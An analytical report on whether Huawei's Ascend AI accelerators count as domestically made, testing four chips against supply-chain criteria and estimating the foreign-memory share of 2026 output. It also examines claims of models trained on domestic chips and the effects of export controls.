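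DFSX's claim of a domestic supply chain would need evidence of who made the memory wafers. One memory designer with expertise in bonding wafers says in a Hong Kong stock exchange filing that it has long-term partnerships with PSMC, a Taiwanese foundry. A Chinese accelerator could therefore avoid HBM and still depend on memory made in Taiwan.

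## Applying the tests to Huawei's chips

Huawei publishes no prospectus, but outsiders know more about its chips than about those of its listed rivals. Laboratories have taken some of the chips apart, and analysts have modelled the supply of parts for the rest. The evidence is good for the Ascend 910C but weaker for the 950PR and 950DT, because no one has published a teardown of either. The 960DT is not on sale yet, so we can only forecast whether it will be domestic.

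### Verdicts on four chips

In the next table, a chip fails a test if a large share of the units sold under its name would fail, because a seller then can't truthfully make the claim about the whole product. The word after each verdict is the level of confidence in it. The cost-share test uses a threshold of 50%, and the continuity test requires half of current output for three years. Both thresholds are illustrative.

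| Test | 910C | 950PR | 950DT | 960DT | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Pass, high | Pass, high | Pass, high | Pass, high | Huawei designs all four |
| Assembly | Pass, medium | Pass, medium | Pass, medium | Pass, medium | A foreign packager would probably need a US licence to supply Huawei |
| Wafer | Fail, high | Pass, medium | Pass, medium | Pass, low | TSMC dies in 910C samples; SMIC is the likely maker of the later dies |
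| Cost-share | Fail, low | Pass, low | Unknown | Unknown | The origin and price of the memory |
| Component | Fail, high | Unknown | Unknown | Fail, low | Korean memory in the 910C; no named maker for the 950's memory; one report about the 960DT |
| Continuity | Fail, high | Fail, medium | Fail, medium | Fail, medium | Foreign memory in the 910C; foreign photoresist and scanners at SMIC |

Many of the 910Cs that Huawei made in 2026 probably have SMIC dies. Those units would pass the wafer test but fail the component test because their memory is foreign.

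Whether the 910C passes the cost-share test depends on who made its logic dies. At $9 to $15 per GB, the Korean memory in one chip costs about $1,150 to $1,920, and two TSMC dies add about $350. The Chinese share of that chip is little more than packaging, which is unlikely to cost as much as the foreign parts, so the chip probably fails. If SMIC made the dies, the chip passes. SMIC gets 14 working dies from a wafer, so at an invented price of $15,000 per wafer, two dies cost about $2,140, which is more than the memory. SMIC's low yield raises the chip's domestic share, because the working dies have to cover the cost of the whole wafer, most of which is wasted.

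SMIC probably makes the logic die in the 950PR and 950DT, and a teardown could raise confidence in this to high. CXMT is the best guess for the maker of the 950PR's memory, so the component verdict leans towards a pass, but it remains unknown because Huawei has used Samsung's LPDDR in some of its phones.

The domestic share of the 950DT's cost depends so heavily on memory prices that it is almost meaningless. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, put the price of a 950DT card above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) in September. Suppose the Chinese parts and packaging cost $4,000, another invented figure. With 96 GB of Korean memory at $15 per GB, 74% of the cost is domestic. If the same card's four Korean memory stacks instead cost $4,000 each, as a Shenzhen broker quoted, the domestic share is 20%, and with Chinese memory it is 100%.

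The 960DT's result on the component test depends on the report, summarised by Stan, that Huawei expects to use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought its next generation of Ascend chips forward by several quarters. If that includes the 960DT, CXMT has less time to expand its HBM production before the launch, which makes Korean memory more likely.

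All four chips fail the continuity test. Production of the 910C would stop when the foreign memory ran out, whatever happened at SMIC. The other three need photoresist, which SMIC buys almost entirely from abroad and can't store for long. A Chinese substitute could keep SMIC's production lines running for a while, so confidence in the result for those three is only medium.

### Why one name can cover different chips

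Huawei sorts both its logic dies and its memory by quality, so chips sold under one name can differ a lot. Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT, with different core counts, memory stack heights and cache sizes, though they think some are simulated or exist only for testing. The chip they tested was a "950PR_9579", which Huawei's monitoring tool listed as "Ascend950PR". The older 910B came in at least four versions, 910B1 to 910B4.

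These suffixes describe performance, and no public source links them to a particular factory. Two chips with the same suffix could have different origins if Huawei ran out of one supplier's parts after making the first, or if the customer for one of them provided its own memory.

Memory capacity may be a better clue for the 950DT. The 144 GB version probably needs 12-high stacks, which CXMT isn't expected to mass-produce until 2027. A 144 GB chip made in 2026 is therefore more likely than a 96 GB one to have Korean memory, unless Huawei has an unreported custom Chinese stack.

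Epoch AI estimates that 80,000 of the 320,000 950DTs made in 2026 have smuggled memory, so a randomly chosen unit has a 25% chance of failing the component test. If Chinese HBM is enough for only 100,000 of the chips, as the autumn reports suggest, the chance rises to 44%. A buyer who needs a domestic chip should ask the seller to state in the contract the maker of the memory dies and the packaging date, because units sold under the same product name can differ in both.

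### The foreign share of a year's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The table divides them by the source of their memory and converts them to H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
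| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Foreign memory is in 510,000 of the chips, or 34%. Those chips provide a larger share of the computing power, 43% or about 380,000 H100-equivalents, because the older 910C has more computing power than either version of the 950. Leaving out the 950PR, 68% of the chips with HBM have foreign memory.

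These percentages measure how many chips would fail the component test because of their memory. All 1.5 million chips pass the designer test, and none pass the continuity test. Huawei may have had roughly 440,000 TSMC dies left, enough for about 176,000 910Cs after packaging losses. Those 910Cs, 12% of the year's chips, would fail the wafer test, and the other 88% would pass if SMIC makes every 950 die. Counting the TSMC dies doesn't raise the 34% figure for the component test, because the 910Cs that contain them already have foreign memory.

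Official market figures normally use the designer test. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that about 2 million AI accelerators were shipped in the first half of 2026, with a rising share of "domestic chips". A 910C with Korean memory would normally count towards that share.

The 43% also depends on the number format. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16-bit speed and compares the 950 at 8-bit speed. If a customer's model uses 8-bit numbers throughout and the 910C has to run it at 16-bit speed, a 910C equals about 0.39 of an H100. The foreign share of the year's computing power would then be about 30%.

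### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the 950PR's memory is Chinese, but Epoch AI says only that Huawei "could" get it from CXMT. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the estimate at a time.

| Change to the estimate | Total units | Foreign share of units | Foreign share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500,000 | 34% | 43% |
| Chinese HBM for 100,000 chips, not 240,000 | 1,360,000 | 38% | 47% |
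| The same shortfall, made up with smuggled HBM | 1,500,000 | 43% | 51% |
| No Chinese HBM | 1,260,000 | 40% | 50% |
| Smuggled memory at $30 per GB, not $15 | 1,385,000 | 29% | 38% |
| Huawei received 70% of the stockpile, not 80% | 1,370,000 | 28% | 36% |
| A quarter of 950PRs have foreign memory | 1,500,000 | 47% | 54% |
| All 950PRs have foreign memory | 1,500,000 | 84% | 86% |

A shortage of Chinese HBM raises the foreign share modestly, because only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. The autumn reports about CXMT make the scenario in the second row at least as likely as the one in the first. If Huawei filled the gap with smuggled memory, just over half of its computing power would come from chips with foreign memory.

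If Huawei made only 500,000 of the 750,000 950PRs it reportedly planned, the foreign share of units would rise to 41%.

The share of Huawei's chips with foreign memory could fall sharply in 2027 even if Chinese factories don't improve, and a seller could describe the fall as rapid progress towards self-sufficiency. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei can't make many more 910Cs. If it made the same number of 950s as in 2026, with the same memory, only 7% of its chips would have foreign memory, but its total computing power would be 39% lower.

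### Models "trained on domestic chips"

Chinese companies increasingly announce that they have trained a model on domestic chips. Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and use tools, and needs much less computing power. As of mid-June 2026, no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips (Shen, 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*).

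Two weeks later the food delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan called it China's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on home-grown hardware, according to Shen's *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (2026). Meituan didn't name the chips, but said it had used Huawei's software for communication between them. The Chinese technology site 数智前线 reported in *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) that the cluster had 50,000 Ascend cards.

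The published training speed can't show which Ascend chip Meituan used. The release figures in 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, give about 48 billion active parameters per token and more than a trillion tokens a day. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so each card had to average

6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 50,000 cards ≈ 67 trillion operations a second

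That is less than a tenth of a 910C's peak 16-bit speed and about a sixth of a 910B's, so a 910B, a 910C or a 950 could have done the work.

Meituan was already showing a preview of the model on 5 June, after more than a month of pre-training. The 950PR had launched only in March, and most of the year's shipments were still to come. Meituan therefore probably used 910Bs or 910Cs, most of which have TSMC dies. If so, its "home-grown hardware" passes the designer test but probably fails the wafer and component tests.

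China Telecom made a more specific claim, which is easier to judge. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the company's technical report, has "domestic chips and frameworks" in its title and describes pre-training a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei gave the same number when China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview in December, according to 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). Chi and Xu report that China Telecom had livestreamed the training for three days, with more than 8,000 Ascend cards on display.

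All this is good evidence that Ascend chips did the training. It doesn't show where their parts came from, and the 910C is the only Ascend chip known to fail both the wafer test and the component test. At eight memory stacks per chip, the cluster needed about 65,500 stacks, probably all or nearly all of them foreign. The word "frameworks" in the title is easier to defend, since the training software was Huawei's MindSpore.

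The third case depends on what "trained" covers. According to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, the Shenzhen government said in June that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips had handled the model's post-training. The chips were 910Cs, according to the headline. DeepSeek had reportedly pre-trained the V4 models on Nvidia hardware. So even if every part of the Ascend chips were Chinese, it would be wrong to say the model was trained entirely on domestic chips.

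*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on similar work with the DeepSeek-V4 family, describes two software routes, Huawei's MindSpeed and TorchTitan-NPU. TorchTitan-NPU adapts an open-source American training library to Ascend chips. Anyone claiming that the whole "stack" is domestic would therefore need to list its software too.

None of these announcements includes evidence of which factories made the dies or memory. A reader can usually infer the origin if the company names the chip and says when it was installed. Without the name, "domestic" shows at most that the designer was Chinese, as in ByteDance's statement, relayed by Chi and Xu, that it pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips.

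### What foreign parts show about export controls

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI take Huawei's reliance on foreign parts as evidence that export controls limit Chinese output. Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own supply chain faster. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made this argument publicly since 2025. Nvidia would sell more chips in China if the controls were looser.

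Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. The gap alone is weak evidence about the controls, because Nvidia was far ahead before they began. The change from the 910C to the 950 is better evidence. When Huawei had to rely on SMIC and Chinese memory, it released a chip with 36% less computing power on paper than its predecessor, and the 950PR has half the 910C's memory bandwidth. A company with free access to TSMC and SK Hynix would have had little reason to do that.

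The comparison somewhat understates the 950, which is faster than the 910C on models that use 8-bit numbers. Huawei also gave up some die area to make the 950 easier to program. But its smaller dies and slower memory are hard to explain without the shortage of foreign parts.

Prices also suggest a shortage. Epoch AI calculated that the 950DT might match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar if the chips cost $20,000 and $40,000 respectively. By September, Huawei was asking $37,255, at which price the 950DT offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar. Export controls can't be the only cause, since memory is expensive everywhere. Nvidia is also reducing the memory in next year's flagship because of cost and limited supply.

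Chinese developers themselves complain of the shortage. Chi and Xu report that at a launch event in December, the founder of the AI company MiniMax gave his new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint. The admission is more convincing because it appeared in a state newspaper's article about the success of domestic chips.

The critics' best evidence comes from the same production estimate. In 2025, nearly all of Huawei's accelerators had foreign memory. If the estimate is right, chips with Chinese memory will provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. That is a large increase for one year, even though about three quarters of it would come from the 950PR, whose slower memory limits what it can do.

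CXMT's behaviour also supports them. The company is moving wafers from very profitable ordinary memory to HBM, and it would have much less reason to do so if Huawei could buy from Samsung. Government pressure plays a part, but the controls gave the government a reason to apply it.

The controls may have backfired most in software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and, according to Epoch AI, went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers failed to complete a training run. At the end of September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main software tools. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report that DeepSeek would use Ascend for its next generation of models. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even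 2027.

China Telecom's engineers adapted their model to the 910C, which is strong at matrix arithmetic but relatively weak in other calculations and in memory bandwidth. They chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which raised training throughput by about 10%, according to *TeleChat to Xing4*. Epoch AI describes how such work could reinforce itself, as scarcity pushes Chinese developers onto Ascend, Huawei learns from their problems what to fix, and better software attracts more developers. It thinks this cycle is at an early stage, with Huawei's software still years behind Nvidia's.

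Other signs of progress are weaker because they are plans or partial measurements:

- The finest wires on SMIC's N+3 process are closer together than those on Intel's 18A, but its transistor density is 38% lower, according to James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*.
- Huawei plans to sell clusters of up to 8,192 Ascend 950s in South Korea. It says the 950PR has about 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20, according to Uko (2026), in *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*. The H20 is a chip that Nvidia weakened to satisfy US export rules, so beating it says little about Nvidia's best products.

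The critics also have to separate the effects of the controls from those of a policy that was already under way. Hefei's government helped to found CXMT in 2016, and Huawei launched the original Ascend 910 in 2019, years before the chip rules of October 2022. China would probably have built some of this supply chain anyway. The controls on finished chips and memory create customers for Chinese suppliers, but the controls on chipmaking machines make it harder for those suppliers to expand.

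Both readings can be true for the next few years. Controls can reduce the number of chips China makes now and also increase the share of parts it makes itself. Gary Ng, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Shen that Chinese AI companies may develop more slowly than American ones while they rely on local suppliers, but that in the long run the country is building an entire domestic supply chain. MiniMax's M4 model is a small example of both effects. The company was short of computing power, so it redesigned the model, and it says the model became 55 times as efficient in two months.

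They conflict over whether China will, in the longer term, make more AI chips than it would have without the controls. The foreign share can't settle this, because nobody can observe the world without controls. If a third of chips have foreign memory, the industry could equally be dependent on foreign suppliers or halfway through replacing them.

Output in 2027 will be more informative, because the stockpile should be gone. To match its estimated 2026 total of 880,000 H100-equivalents without foreign memory, Huawei would have to increase its output of chips with Chinese memory by about 76% in a year. If it does, the critics' case will look much stronger. If output falls towards 500,000, then 2026 production depended on foreign parts, as SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI maintain.
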